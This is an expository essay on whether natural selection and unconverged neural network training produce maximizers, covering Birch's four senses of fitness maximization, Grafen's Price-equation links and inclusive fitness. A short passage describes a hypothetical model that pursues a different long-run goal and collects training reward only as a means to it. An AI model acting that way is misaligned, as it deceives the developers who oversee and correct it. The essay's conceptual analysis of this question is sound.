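# Maximization at Equilibrium in Evolution and in Unconverged Neural Network Training

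## What it means to say that selection or training produces a maximizer

Biologists often say that natural selection makes organisms behave as if they were trying to maximize their reproductive success. Similarly, people who study artificial intelligence describe a trained model as maximizing the score that its developers used to train it. Both descriptions infer a fact about a product from a fact about the process that made it. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on how far the process got. Natural selection may still be changing a population when a biologist studies it, and developers may end a training run while the score is still improving. The question is whether a process that improves a quantity but stops early produces a maximizer of that quantity.

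### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, offspring that tend to resemble their parents, and variants that leave different numbers of offspring. The geneticist Richard Lewontin put the theory in roughly this form in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with long legs run faster and catch more prey, so they starve less often and raise more cubs, which inherit the long legs. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population, whether or not the wolves have any notion of reproduction.

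Biologists call reproductive success *fitness*. The standard measure for an individual is the number of its offspring that reach adulthood, and the mean fitness of a population is the average over its members. This measure is hard to apply when animals affect one another's offspring, so in 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed *inclusive fitness*, which is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Relatedness measures genetic similarity, and is 1 between an individual and itself, one half between full siblings, and 0 between an individual and a random member of the population. Hamilton's rule, which follows from this, is that a trait that leaves its bearer with *c* fewer offspring and gives *b* extra offspring to others of relatedness *r* will spread if *rb* > *c*, provided that the effects of different social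 acts add up.

When a pair of long-tailed tits loses its nest late in the season, one of the birds often helps feed another pair's chicks. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) estimates both sides of Hamilton's rule for a population in Sheffield. Each extra helper added about 0.29 male chicks per brood to the next year's breeders. Helpers had an average relatedness of only 0.16 to the chicks they fed. Weighting the benefit by relatedness reduces it to 0.0467, and a small gain in the father's survival raises it to 0.0479. The cost, a lower chance that the helper lives to breed again, was 0.0287 in the same units. The cost estimate is less certain than the benefit estimate. In the raw data, helpers survived better than birds that declined to help. The researchers attributed this to the decliners' poor condition and inferred the cost from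 a third group of birds that had no relative to help.

Even taken at face value, the result shows only that helping is better than not helping on average. It does not show that the birds help in the best way available to them, and in fact a substantial share of them feed unrelated chicks, to their own detriment and with no benefit in return.

Inclusive fitness leaves out the part of the help an individual receives that differs from the population average. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain that each offspring should be counted only once and credited to the individual whose action made the difference. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, give a reason more directly related to maximization. A quantity that an organism could appear to maximize has to depend on what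 the organism does, but its total number of offspring is partly outside its control because it cannot adjust the genes of its social partners.

Levin and Grafen limit the resulting principle to equilibrium, where organisms should look like rational actors who pick, from the available phenotypes (bodily and behavioral traits), the one with the highest value. Wild and West, who defend inclusive fitness against recent critics, call the principle an approximation. An organism that fits it exactly is an *as-if maximizer*, a system whose behavior matches that of an agent choosing the best available option by some measure, whatever goes on inside it.

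### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its *parameters*. To train one, developers choose a *training objective*, which is either a *loss* to be lowered or a *reward* to be raised. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Its gradient is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and *gradient descent* takes a small step the opposite way, many times over:

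θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for the parameters at step t, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. In the stochastic version, which is the usual one, each step uses only a random portion of the training data. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which places this procedure in a wider family of selection processes, points out that a biologist could put a minus sign in front of the loss and call it fitness without changing anything in the mathematics. It also describes the steps as large far from an optimum and small close to one. (The inference does not run backward: small steps can also come from a flat stretch a long way from any optimum.)

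Developers usually train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and its loss is lower the more probability it gave to the actual next word. *Post-training* then refines the model for specific tasks. Developers increasingly look to post-training to improve capabilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

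Much of post-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs and a reward function scores them. The model's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output in each situation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how a single training step changes the policy. The model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt. It then changes the parameters so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less so. In one of the paper's experiments, a small language model answered 16 arithmetic questions per update, eight times each, and was rewarded only for correct answers. Each run lasted 100 updates, a number the experimenters chose and not a natural stopping point.

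### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls an organism or a model a maximizer may mean that selection or training pushes some quantity toward higher values. They may instead mean that the organism or model scores as high as possible on that quantity, or that it chooses actions because it expects them to raise the quantity.

A process can increase a quantity at each step, and its product can pursue that quantity or achieve its highest possible value. Nearly any combination of these three properties is possible. A training run that ends after ten updates may raise the reward at every update and still produce a poor model. A beginner at chess tries to win but mostly loses. A printed card listing the right move for every position in tic-tac-toe has no goal, yet it scores as well as any player could.

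Early stopping most directly threatens the inference from a process pushing a score upward to the score reaching its maximum. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks which reinforcement learning algorithms really optimize their reward. It requests either results that hold after a finite amount of training or an argument that the limit of infinite training is a reasonable approximation of practice. A theorem about the limit does not by itself determine the score of a model whose training stopped at update 100.

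A claim that something scores "as high as possible" must also specify which options are possible. A wolf can maximize its fitness without having wings if wings are not among its options. For a neural network, the options could be every answer that anyone could write, or only the behavior that some setting of this network's parameters would produce. A model could be the best in the narrower set and still do badly compared with the broader one. Calling something an as-if maximizer is a claim of this kind about its score. It has to choose the best available option, but it need not represent the options or want anything.

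Whether selection or training produces something that pursues a quantity is a separate question from whether it produces something that scores high on it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives humans as an example. Evolution favored people who left more offspring, but people act on pleasure, love and curiosity. Those motives used to go along with having more children, but with contraception available they no longer do. The example is good evidence that pushing a quantity upward need not produce a creature that pursues it. It is weaker evidence that selection fails to produce high scores, because the environment changed, and motives that now lower reproduction may have served it very well before.

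Alex Turner makes the corresponding argument for AI in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so a model rewarded for picking up trash acquires routines for recognizing and collecting trash, and need not come to value reward. This claim is about what the model pursues, so it is compatible with the model achieving an excellent score. A reply in the forum discussion objects that training can also produce a network that contains its own learning algorithm, in which case it may be too simple to describe training as strengthening separate routines.

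Even a perfect score would not show what a model pursues. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several different kinds of model that could all earn the maximum reward in training. One has reward as its goal. Another has a different long-run goal and collects reward as a means to it, and a third has a patchwork of narrow habits that covers every training task. The post also predicts that real models will fall short of the maximum, because nobody optimizes them arbitrarily hard.

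### Birch's four senses of fitness maximization

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes four meanings of "selection maximizes fitness" in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. The claim can concern the mean fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual, and it can describe either the state at equilibrium or the direction of change. Equilibrium here means *population-genetic equilibrium*, a state in which gene frequencies no longer change.

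| | State at equilibrium | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| **Population mean** | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives the population toward greater mean fitness. |
| **Individual** | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that maximizes its own fitness among the feasible options. | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives the population toward the point where every organism has such a phenotype. |

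The left-hand column is about scoring as high as possible, and the right-hand column is about an upward push. None of the four requires that an organism pursue fitness. Birch notes that some theorists would not count MAX-B as maximization, because a process can reliably move upward without any guarantee of where it ends up. The maximum in MAX-A may be only a local one, separated from a higher peak by a valley.

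MAX-C is the closest of the four to how field biologists talk, and it has an advantage over MAX-A when organisms interact. If each animal makes the best response to what the others do, each maximizes its fitness given the others' behavior, even though all of them might do better if they all behaved differently. So MAX-C can describe a population whose mean fitness is far from a maximum.

Both equilibrium senses are "if and only if" claims, which matters for early stopping. If MAX-C is true, then a population that has not reached a stable equilibrium must contain at least some organisms without the best feasible phenotype. The shortfall might be tiny, and we can't tell its size from MAX-C. But someone who relies on MAX-C to call organisms maximizers cannot also hold that every organism in a population still approaching equilibrium is a maximizer.

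All four senses are contested, and population geneticists have models in which each one fails. Alan Grafen's proofs connecting gene frequency change to optimal behavior concern both columns of the table's row for individuals.

### The same four senses for training

To apply the table to training, we replace mean fitness with the model's average score across its training situations, and an individual's phenotype with the model's behavior in a single situation. In the next table, "settled" means that the parameters have stopped changing. The loss or the behavior can level off while the parameters are still changing.

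| | Once training has settled | While training continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | Counterpart of MAX-A: the parameters have settled if and only if the average score is at a maximum. | Counterpart of MAX-B: updates reliably raise the average score. |
| **Each situation** | Counterpart of MAX-C: the parameters have settled if and only if the model does the best available thing in every situation. | Counterpart of MAX-D: updates reliably move the policy toward doing the best available thing in every situation. |

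The "best available thing" depends on the stage of training. In reinforcement learning, it is an output with the highest expected reward. In pretraining, it is a set of probabilities that matches how often each word follows the text so far, though it is odd to call that a choice.

The comparison is closest in the right-hand column. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) argues that selection in effect computes gradients of fitness, and cites a 2021 result that random mutation of a network's weights approximates gradient descent with some noise added. The two still differ because a gradient step goes in a direction calculated to improve the score, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. The resemblance between individual steps also doesn't show whether either process has converged.

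The rows fit less well. They differ in biology mostly because organisms affect one another's fitness, but in training because all situations share one set of parameters. A change that improves the model's arithmetic may therefore worsen its translations, and a limited network may have to do less than its best in some situations to reach its best average.

A more basic problem is that a population has many members, while training usually adjusts one set of parameters. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* accepts this and treats the network as a single entity whose state changes, which leaves only situations to average over. Another option is to look for a population inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that the random initial weights supply the variation, and that gradient descent amplifies the weight patterns that reduce error. The post on behavioral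 selection similarly looks at "cognitive patterns", computations within the model that gain or lose influence over its actions. In both versions the fittest thing is a part of the network, and training can strongly favor a part without making the whole network a maximizer of anything.

Soubki and colleagues treat each input-output pair as a member of the population. An update gives each pair a weight, its new probability divided by its old one, so an answer that goes from 10% to 12% has a weight of 1.2. This weight serves as relative fitness, so the mathematics of selection carries over exactly. But an answer does not choose anything, so it cannot be an as-if maximizer in the way a bird can. If something in this picture behaves like an agent picking the best option, it is the model, which corresponds to the whole population rather than to any member of it.

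## Grafen's four links between gene frequency change and optimal behavior

*The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen 2008) traces the dispute over whether selection maximizes fitness to a confusion between population means and individuals, the two rows of Birch's table. Population geneticists were asking about mean fitness, which depends on the mix of genotypes in the whole population, a mix that no animal chooses. Field biologists were asking about an individual's traits or behavior, such as its height or its readiness to mate with a male of a given tail length. So a proof that mean fitness sometimes falls does not settle whether individuals behave optimally.

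In his formal Darwinism project, Grafen tries to state the field biologists' version exactly and find out how much of it follows from genetics. He uses one piece of mathematics to describe changes in gene frequency and another to describe choosing the best of several options, then proves four statements that connect them.

### The Price equation

George Price published the equation for gene frequency change in 1970. Grafen's derivation starts with a population at two moments, and assumes that everyone alive at the later moment is an offspring of someone alive at the earlier one. It needs three numbers for each parent *i*:

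- pᵢ is the frequency of some gene within the parent. This is 0 or 1 in a haploid organism, which has one copy of each gene, and can also be one half in a diploid organism such as a human, which has two.
- wᵢ is the parent's number of successful gametes, meaning reproductive cells that ended up in an offspring. For a haploid organism that reproduces alone, this is its number of offspring.
- Δpᵢ is the gene's frequency among those gametes minus its frequency in the parent.

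Each parent contributes wᵢ gametes, in which the gene has frequency pᵢ + Δpᵢ. The gene's frequency in the new generation is therefore

p′ = Σ(pᵢ + Δpᵢ)wᵢ / Σwᵢ

Let p̄ be the average frequency among the parents. Subtracting it from both sides gives the change, Δp̄:

Δp̄ = Σ(pᵢ − p̄ + Δpᵢ)wᵢ / Σwᵢ

Now multiply both sides by w̄, the average number of successful gametes, which is Σwᵢ divided by the number of parents *n*. The Σwᵢ cancels:

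w̄Δp̄ = (1/n)Σ(pᵢ − p̄)wᵢ + (1/n)ΣwᵢΔpᵢ

The first sum on the right is the covariance between pᵢ and wᵢ, which is positive when parents with more of the gene tend to leave more offspring. The other is an ordinary average over the population, for which we can write E. Dividing by w̄ gives the form that Grafen prefers, partly because changes in this form add up over generations:

Δp̄ = Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ/w̄) + E[(wᵢ/w̄)Δpᵢ]

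The covariance is the selection term and the average is the transmission term.

Consider four haploid individuals that leave 1, 2, 2 and 3 offspring, where the second and fourth carry a gene and pass it on faithfully. The gene starts at a frequency of 0.5. Its carriers leave five of the eight offspring, so it rises to 0.625. The equation gives the same answer. The average number of offspring is 2, and the covariance between carrying the gene and number of offspring is

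¼ × [(−0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) + (−0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 3)] = 0.25

Dividing by 2 gives a change of 0.125. The transmission term is zero here. But if a mutation removed the gene from one of the fourth individual's three offspring, Δpᵢ for that parent would be −1/3 and the transmission term would be −0.125. The gene's frequency would stay at 0.5, even though selection favored the gene as strongly as before.

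The equation holds for every gene in the population and is linear in gene frequency, so it also holds for any weighted sum of gene frequencies within an individual. Grafen calls such a sum a *p-score*. For example, the heritable part of an animal's height is a p-score if we treat it as the sum of many small contributions from different genes. Grafen also allows hypothetical p-scores, which assign each individual an arbitrary number whether or not any actual genes match it.

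Hypothetical p-scores matter for the proofs because they can reveal selection even when no actual gene changes in frequency. Suppose that only one gene varies in our population, and the first and fourth individuals carry it. They leave 1 + 3 = 4 of the eight offspring, so its frequency stays at 0.5. But a hypothetical p-score that is 1 for the fourth individual and 0 for the rest would rise from 0.25 to 0.375, because that individual leaves three of the eight offspring.

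### Optimization programs

So far this is bookkeeping. The equation uses each individual's number of offspring without any account of where the number came from, or of what else the individual could have done. For that we need an *optimization program*, which is a set of available options together with a quantity for the choice to make as large as possible. Grafen writes Φ for the set of phenotypes an individual could have and f(φ) for the success of a particular phenotype φ:

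choose φ in Φ to maximize f(φ)

*A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen, 2002) gives an example from foraging. An animal moving between patches of food has to decide how long to stay in each one. The options are the possible staying times, and the quantity to be maximized is the rate at which the animal gains energy. An option can also be a rule for responding to information, within limits. A stag can't change the size of its skeleton in response to a rainy summer, but it may be able to change the times of day when it feeds.

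We can write down an optimization program without assuming that the animal solves it. Grafen counts this as an advantage, because we can then ask separately whether selection produces animals that solve it.

To connect the program to the Price equation, Grafen assumes that an individual's genotype determines its phenotype and that its phenotype determines its number of successful gametes. That number is f(φ), the quantity to maximize. The model does not restrict how genes produce phenotypes.

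### Scope and potential for selection

The four links use two more terms. There is *scope for selection* if the expected change in some possible p-score is not zero. When inheritance is fair, this happens exactly when existing individuals differ in fitness. There is *potential for selection* if some available phenotype would spread once it appeared in the population.

To test for potential, Grafen imagines switching one individual to a different phenotype and marking that individual with a p-score of 1 and everyone else with 0. If all *n* individuals were equally successful before the switch, the covariance between the mark and the number of offspring is

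((n − 1)/n²) × δ

where δ is the change in the switched individual's number of offspring. The mark spreads only if δ is positive.

Suppose that all four of our individuals leave 2 offspring, while an available phenotype would leave 3. There is no scope for selection, because no p-score can covary with a number that is the same for everyone. But there is potential for selection, because switching one individual to the better phenotype would give it 3 of the 9 offspring and raise its mark from 1/4 to 1/3. If instead all four leave 3 offspring and no available phenotype would leave more, there is neither scope nor potential. Switching one individual to a phenotype that leaves 2 would give it 2 of the 11 offspring and lower its mark from 0.25 to about 0.18.

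If the set of options excludes the phenotype that would leave 3 offspring, the population in which everyone leaves 2 has no potential for selection, and its members count as optimal. Birch notes that the mathematics allows any set of options, and that a sensible set contains the phenotypes already in the population plus the biologically feasible alternatives. Biologists have to determine which alternatives are feasible without help from the theorems.

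### The four links and their proofs

The 2002 paper proves these four statements:

1. If every individual has a best available phenotype, there is no scope for selection and no potential for selection.
2. If all individuals are equally successful but fall short of the best available phenotype, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential.
3. If individuals differ in success, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in every p-score equals its covariance with success.
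4. If there is no scope for selection and no potential for selection, every individual has a best available phenotype.

"Success" here means the value that an individual attains on the quantity in the optimization program, measured relative to the population average. The example covers all four links:

| Offspring of the four individuals | Best available phenotype | Scope | Potential | Links that apply |
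|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | worth 3 | yes | yes | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | worth 3 | no | yes | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | worth 3 | no | no | 1 and 4 |

The 2008 paper proves Links 1 and 4 in their simplest form. For Link 1, suppose that every individual already has a best available phenotype. They must all be equally successful, since anyone who did worse than another would not have a best phenotype. Success is therefore constant, and its covariance with any p-score is zero. With fair inheritance the transmission term is zero too, so no p-score changes and there is no scope for selection. There is also no potential for selection, because no alternative can leave more offspring than a phenotype that is already best. So δ is never positive, and no alternative would spread.

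To prove Link 4, suppose that there is neither scope nor potential. If individuals differed in their numbers of offspring, we could use those numbers as a hypothetical p-score. Its covariance with the number of offspring would be the variance of that number, which is positive, so this p-score would change. That contradicts the assumption of no scope, so all individuals must be equally successful. Since there is also no potential, no available phenotype does better than the ones they have, so each individual has a best available phenotype.

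Link 2 covers the case where everyone is equally successful but falls short of the best phenotype. There is then no scope for selection, but switching one individual to the best phenotype would make δ positive. Link 3 is the Price equation without the transmission term. Birch points out that the first three links together imply the fourth, because individuals are either all optimal, all equally suboptimal or unequal, and only the first case has neither scope nor potential for selection.

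Grafen admits that the simple results are unsurprising and that the proofs mostly keep track of notation. He uses them to derive the description of behavior as optimal from genetics, rather than assume it, and to show which assumptions the derivation requires.

One of those assumptions is hidden in the phrase "with fair inheritance". A diploid parent with one copy of a gene passes it on in about half of its gametes, but in any given case chance may produce more or fewer. The transmission term is then zero on average and not exactly. Grafen deals with this by bringing chance into the model, so that the equation is about expected changes:

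E[Δp̄] = Cov(pᵢ, E[wᵢ/w̄])

On the left side and inside the covariance, E now stands for an average over all possible outcomes of chance events, including the weather, predators and the shuffling of genes.

Adding chance also changes what counts as optimal, which is now to maximize average *relative* success, meaning an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, and that in a large population the average individual leaves 4 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. A phenotype that leaves 5 in a good year and 1 in a bad year has an average relative success of (5/4 + 1/1)/2 = 1.125. One that leaves 4 and 2 has (4/4 + 2/1)/2 = 1.5. Both average 3 offspring, but selection favors the second because an extra offspring makes up a larger share of the next generation when few others are born.

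### What the links imply while selection continues

Links 1 and 4 concern equilibrium, where no individual could do better and nothing could spread. Links 2 and 3 hold out of equilibrium, so not all of Grafen's results require it. The 2002 paper draws attention to these "out-of-equilibrium links", and *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen, 2006) contrasts them with other work on the foundations of the subject, which had dealt only with the final outcome of evolution.

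Links 2 and 3 apply only to populations in which at least one individual is not an as-if maximizer. Link 2 applies only when every individual falls short of the best available phenotype. Link 3 applies only when individuals differ in success, so at least one must fall short.

Link 3 also doesn't show how large the shortfall is. In the population that leaves 1, 2, 2 and 3 offspring, the gene's frequency rises by 0.125 whether the best available phenotype would leave 3 offspring or 300, because the covariance depends only on the individuals that exist.

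Link 3 also does not determine where the gene's frequency ends up. If the eight offspring in the example reproduce as their parents did, they leave 18 offspring, 13 of which carry the gene, so its frequency rises again, from 0.625 to about 0.72. If conditions change instead, so that each of the five carriers leaves one offspring and each of the three others leaves two, the frequency falls to 5/11, or about 0.45. Link 3 holds in both cases and describes the same first step in each. It would also hold in a population whose gene frequencies cycled.

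The same limit applies to R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" of 1930, which follows from the Price equation if we choose the heritable part of relative fitness as the p-score. The covariance of this part with relative fitness equals its own variance, so selection raises its average by that variance, which can't be negative. In the example, the relative fitnesses (numbers of offspring divided by the average) are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, and their variance is 0.125. If they are fully heritable, the average number of offspring rises by 12.5%, from 2 to 2.25, as long as nothing else changes. Grafen (2019), in *Should we ask for more than consistency of Darwinism with Mendelism?*, regards the theorem as Fisher's own formal Darwinism project.

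However, a gene's effect on fitness can depend on which other genes are common, and selection changes how common those genes are. The p-score that rises in one generation may therefore be a different weighted sum from the one that rises in the next. As Grafen explains, the theorem does not guarantee that any single trait increases for more than one generation.

Grafen wrote in 2008 that the results do not give the conditions under which a population will consist of optimal individuals, "nor even whether that is to be expected". Such conclusions would need further assumptions about how populations change over time. He added that the results suggest that populations at equilibrium will often consist of optimal individuals or be close to it, but this is not one of the theorems. By 2014 he was writing of "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", in a passage that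 Birch quotes and disputes. The 2008 statement is the better guide to what the proofs establish, because the four links were the same in 2008 and 2014.

### Why the equation cannot forecast later generations

A model is *dynamically sufficient* if its output contains everything needed to run it again for the next generation. The Price equation, as Grafen uses it, is not dynamically sufficient because it gives the average p-score of the offspring but not their genotypes or how many offspring they will have.

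In a diploid population, the current frequency of a gene is not enough to predict its frequency in the next generation, because the prediction also depends on how gametes pair. Suppose that half of the successful gametes carry version A of a gene and half carry version B. The offspring could all be AB, they could be half AA and half BB, or, if pairing is random, they would be a quarter AA, half AB and a quarter BB. The frequency of B is 0.5 in all three cases. Now let AA individuals have 1 successful gamete each and AB and BB individuals have 3. One generation later, the expected frequency of B is still 0.5 if all the offspring were AB, but it is 0.6 after random pairing and 0.75 if they were half AA and half BB.

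Grafen attributes the insufficiency to the assumptions and not to the equation, because the model deliberately leaves open how gametes combine into offspring. A theory that specified mating and the arrangement of genes would apply only to populations that matched it, while Grafen's links apply whether a trait depends on one gene or hundreds, and however those genes interact. The links are also exact about the step they describe. Biologists can often count an animal's offspring, but could rarely reconstruct the genomes of a whole generation and how they were put together.

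Grafen also argues that a theory with the full dynamics is very unlikely to yield a different optimization principle, because it would have to be consistent with the links. This is a good reason to think that the links identify the right quantity, but it does not show whether a population gets close to maximizing that quantity, or how long that would take. Grafen concedes that researchers have done little work on the purposes for which the simpler information is inadequate. He suspects, for example, that the framework may not account for the rate at which chromosomes exchange genes, since selection on that trait probably depends on the omitted details.

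### The assumptions

The links require fair inheritance, which means that there is no mutation, each of a parent's gene copies has the same chance of entering a successful gamete, and all the genes in a p-score follow the same pattern of inheritance. Genes on the Y chromosome pass only from fathers to sons, so they need a separate optimization program from genes on most other chromosomes, and what is best for one set of genes may not be best for the other.

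Potential for selection concerns what would happen if a new phenotype appeared, but the model has no mutation to produce one. A population could therefore remain in the situation of Link 2 forever, with everyone leaving 2 offspring when an unused option would yield 3. Grafen responds that a small, realistic mutation rate is unlikely to disturb the results much. That is plausible for the change from one generation to the next, where few individuals carry new mutations. Over long periods, however, whether the better option ever appears may depend on the supply of mutations.

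Individuals must also face the same problem. The Price equation describes a whole population, but an optimization program has a single decision-maker, so Grafen needs a condition under which one program can represent everyone. In the 2008 paper, this condition is *strategic equivalence*, which requires that each phenotype has the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, whichever individual has it. Lightning may kill one animal and spare another, but it must have been equally likely to strike either. The condition rules out lasting differences between individuals, such as those between males and females or between animals born in rich and poor territories. The 2002 version also assumes that generations do not overlap and that one individual's phenotype does not affect another's success.

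Even when all these conditions hold, the links concern gene frequencies, not how genes combine into genotypes. Optimal parents may therefore have suboptimal offspring, for example when individuals with two different versions of a gene do best.

### The extension to inclusive fitness

The 2006 paper drops the assumption that individuals do not affect one another, and so needs inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximize. To bring it in, Grafen regroups the terms of the Price equation. The original equation adds up all the effects that each individual *receives*. The new version adds up all the effects that each individual *causes*, and weights each one by the actor's relatedness to the recipient. For individuals with the same number of gene copies, the quantity that now covaries with the p-score is

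(effect on own offspring) + Σ r × (effect on the offspring of others)

This is the part of inclusive fitness that depends on the individual's actions. The regrouping leaves a remainder, which Grafen calls the *Hamilton residual*, and relatedness is the weight that makes it zero or negligible. Suppose a gene has a frequency of 0.2 in the population and a diploid actor has two copies. The gene's frequency within the actor is then 1, which is 0.8 above the population average. Its frequency in the actor's full siblings is 0.6 on average, which is half as far above, so one half is the right weight for helping them.

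Grafen proves all four links again with inclusive fitness in place of the number of successful gametes. The result covers any number of types of social action at once, while most earlier derivations dealt with one at a time. It therefore supports a claim about the animal's behavior as a whole, not just about whether a particular kind of helping will spread.

In the extension, the actor alone must control what it does and how large the effect is, and an action's effect on fitness must not depend on how common the behavior is. Individuals must still face the same problem. The effects of different actions must also add up, so that the benefit of help from two neighbors is the sum of what each would have given alone.

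Grafen gives an invented example of how easily the requirement of a common problem fails. In some bees and wasps, sisters build a nest together. Suppose a female can either have two daughters of her own or help her sister have four instead of two, and each of her sister's daughters counts as 0.75 of one of her own. By helping, she loses 2 daughters and gains the equivalent of 1.5, so she does better to have her own. But suppose two daughters working together have a 10% chance of founding a nest, while four have a 60% chance. Counted in nests, she loses 0.1 and gains 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.375, so helping is better. An extra daughter is worth more to a mother who already has two, so a single optimization program that counts all daughters equally will give the wrong answer.

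The social evolution theorists Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset object to the additivity requirement. They point out that Grafen requires the effects of phenotypes to add up, whereas Hamilton's 1964 model requires only the effects of genes to do so. Hamilton's weaker condition allows phenotypes to interact, as Lehmann and Rousset think they usually do in social life.

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, try to narrow this gap by assuming that if two behaviors are available, so is any random mixture of them. A mutant may then differ from the rest of the population only by cooperating slightly more often. If two relatives each independently cooperate on one extra occasion in a hundred, their extra acts coincide only once in ten thousand occasions. Any special effect of both cooperating at once hardly matters, so the effects of the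 genes nearly add up even though the effects of the behaviors do not.

Levin and Grafen also change how they measure inclusive fitness. Let V(i, j) be the payoff to an individual that plays *i* against a partner that plays *j*, the usual behavior in the population. The inclusive fitness of playing *i* is then

V(i, j) + r[V(j, i) − V(j, j)]

so the individual gets credit only for the difference it makes to its partner, and not for the partner's whole payoff. In two published models whose authors had not found that individuals maximize inclusive fitness, this version of it is at a maximum at equilibrium. The argument works because the mutants differ little from a population that nearly all behaves in one way. It therefore says much less about populations in which several very different behaviors are common and selection among them is still strong.

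### Where the project went next

Other papers from 2006 onward relaxed more of the assumptions. One allowed offspring of different sexes or sizes, and weighted each kind by its expected contribution to later generations. In 2009, Andy Gardner and Grafen asked whether the links also hold for groups. According to Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, Gardner and Grafen concluded that only groups of clones and, to a lesser extent, groups that suppress competition among their members can count as adapted units.

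The most general version of the Price equation in the project comes from Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen (2017), in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*. It covers finite populations with overlapping generations, unpredictable environments and a changing mix of *classes*, which can be ages, sexes or degrees of physical condition. Each class has a *reproductive value*, the share of a distant future gene pool that should descend from one of its members. An individual's fitness compares what it achieved in a year with what its class would predict:

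F = (W − v)/v

Here v is the reproductive value of the individual's class, and W is the reproductive value of the individual's surviving self plus its share of the reproductive value of its offspring. For example, a ten-year-old might have a 90% chance of surviving the year and three newborn offspring, each shared equally with a mate. If newborns have a value of 1, and ten- and eleven-year-olds have a value of 2, then W is 0.9 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.3, and F is 0.65. An individual whose W equals v has a fitness of 0, and one whose W is twice v has a fitness of 1.

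With this definition, the expected change in gene frequency due to selection again depends only on average fitness, however much the environment varies. But the model lets genes affect phenotypes for just one year, after which everyone has the same phenotype, so the result covers only that year's change. Crewe and colleagues acknowledge that giving up dynamic sufficiency has drawbacks, which they weigh against the simplicity of the result. They could not establish definitive links to the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies (strategies that no rare alternative can invade), and they call doing so a very desirable next step.

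## Where selection fails to reach or approach an optimum

Grafen's Links 1 and 4 tie optimal behavior to the absence of both scope and potential for selection. Biologists can't easily observe that absence, because it depends partly on phenotypes that no one in the population has. They can more easily find out whether gene frequencies have stopped changing. But a population can settle in this way without consisting of optimal individuals, as in the textbook example of sickle-cell anemia, so biologists can't infer from stable gene frequencies that its members are maximizers without knowing how their genes work.

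### A settled population of mostly suboptimal individuals

An *allele* is one of the versions of a gene. A person who inherits the sickle allele from both parents has sickle-cell anemia, while a person who inherits it from only one parent is resistant to malaria. Where malaria is common, people with one copy do best. Geneticists call this *heterozygote advantage*, because a *heterozygote* has two different alleles of a gene. (A *homozygote* has two copies of the same allele.)

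Suppose that fitness is 0.8 for people with two ordinary alleles, 1 for people with one of each, and 0.2 for people with two sickle alleles. These are round numbers for illustration. Let q be the frequency of the sickle allele, and assume that mating is random, so that any copy of either allele has a probability q of being paired with a sickle allele. The average fitness of the carriers of a copy is then

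ordinary allele: 0.8(1 − q) + q

sickle allele: (1 − q) + 0.2q

The two are equal when q is 0.2. If the sickle allele is rarer than that, most of its copies are in resistant heterozygotes and it spreads. If it is more common, too many copies are in people with anemia and it declines. Its frequency therefore settles at 0.2 and returns there after a small disturbance.

At that point, 64% of newborns have two ordinary alleles, 32% have one of each, and 4% have two sickle alleles. Mean fitness is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.84. Gene frequencies have stopped changing, and 68% of individuals lack the best phenotype. As Birch points out in *Fitness maximization*, mean fitness is still at a maximum, because any other frequency of the sickle allele would lower it. So the population fits MAX-A, the equilibrium claim about mean fitness, but violates MAX-C, the equilibrium claim about individuals.

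The case does not refute Grafen's links. Individuals differ in fitness, so there is scope for selection in his sense. For example, a hypothetical p-score of 1 for heterozygotes and 0 for everyone else would rise from 0.32 to 0.32/0.84, or about 0.38. There is also potential for selection. An allele that gave resistance to malaria without ever causing anemia would have a fitness of 1 in a population that averages 0.84, so its frequency would grow by about 19% per generation while it was rare. The link that applies here is link 3, which correctly implies that the sickle allele's frequency stays the same, because the allele's covariance with fitness is zero.

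Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that this defense relies on an unusually wide meaning of "scope for selection", which covers genes that could exist but don't. If the term covered only the genes present, the settled population would have no scope for selection despite large differences in fitness, and Grafen's 2002 version of Link 3 would be false. They also note that his 2014 version leaves out the claim about scope and keeps only the covariance.

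### An optimal population that does not stay optimal

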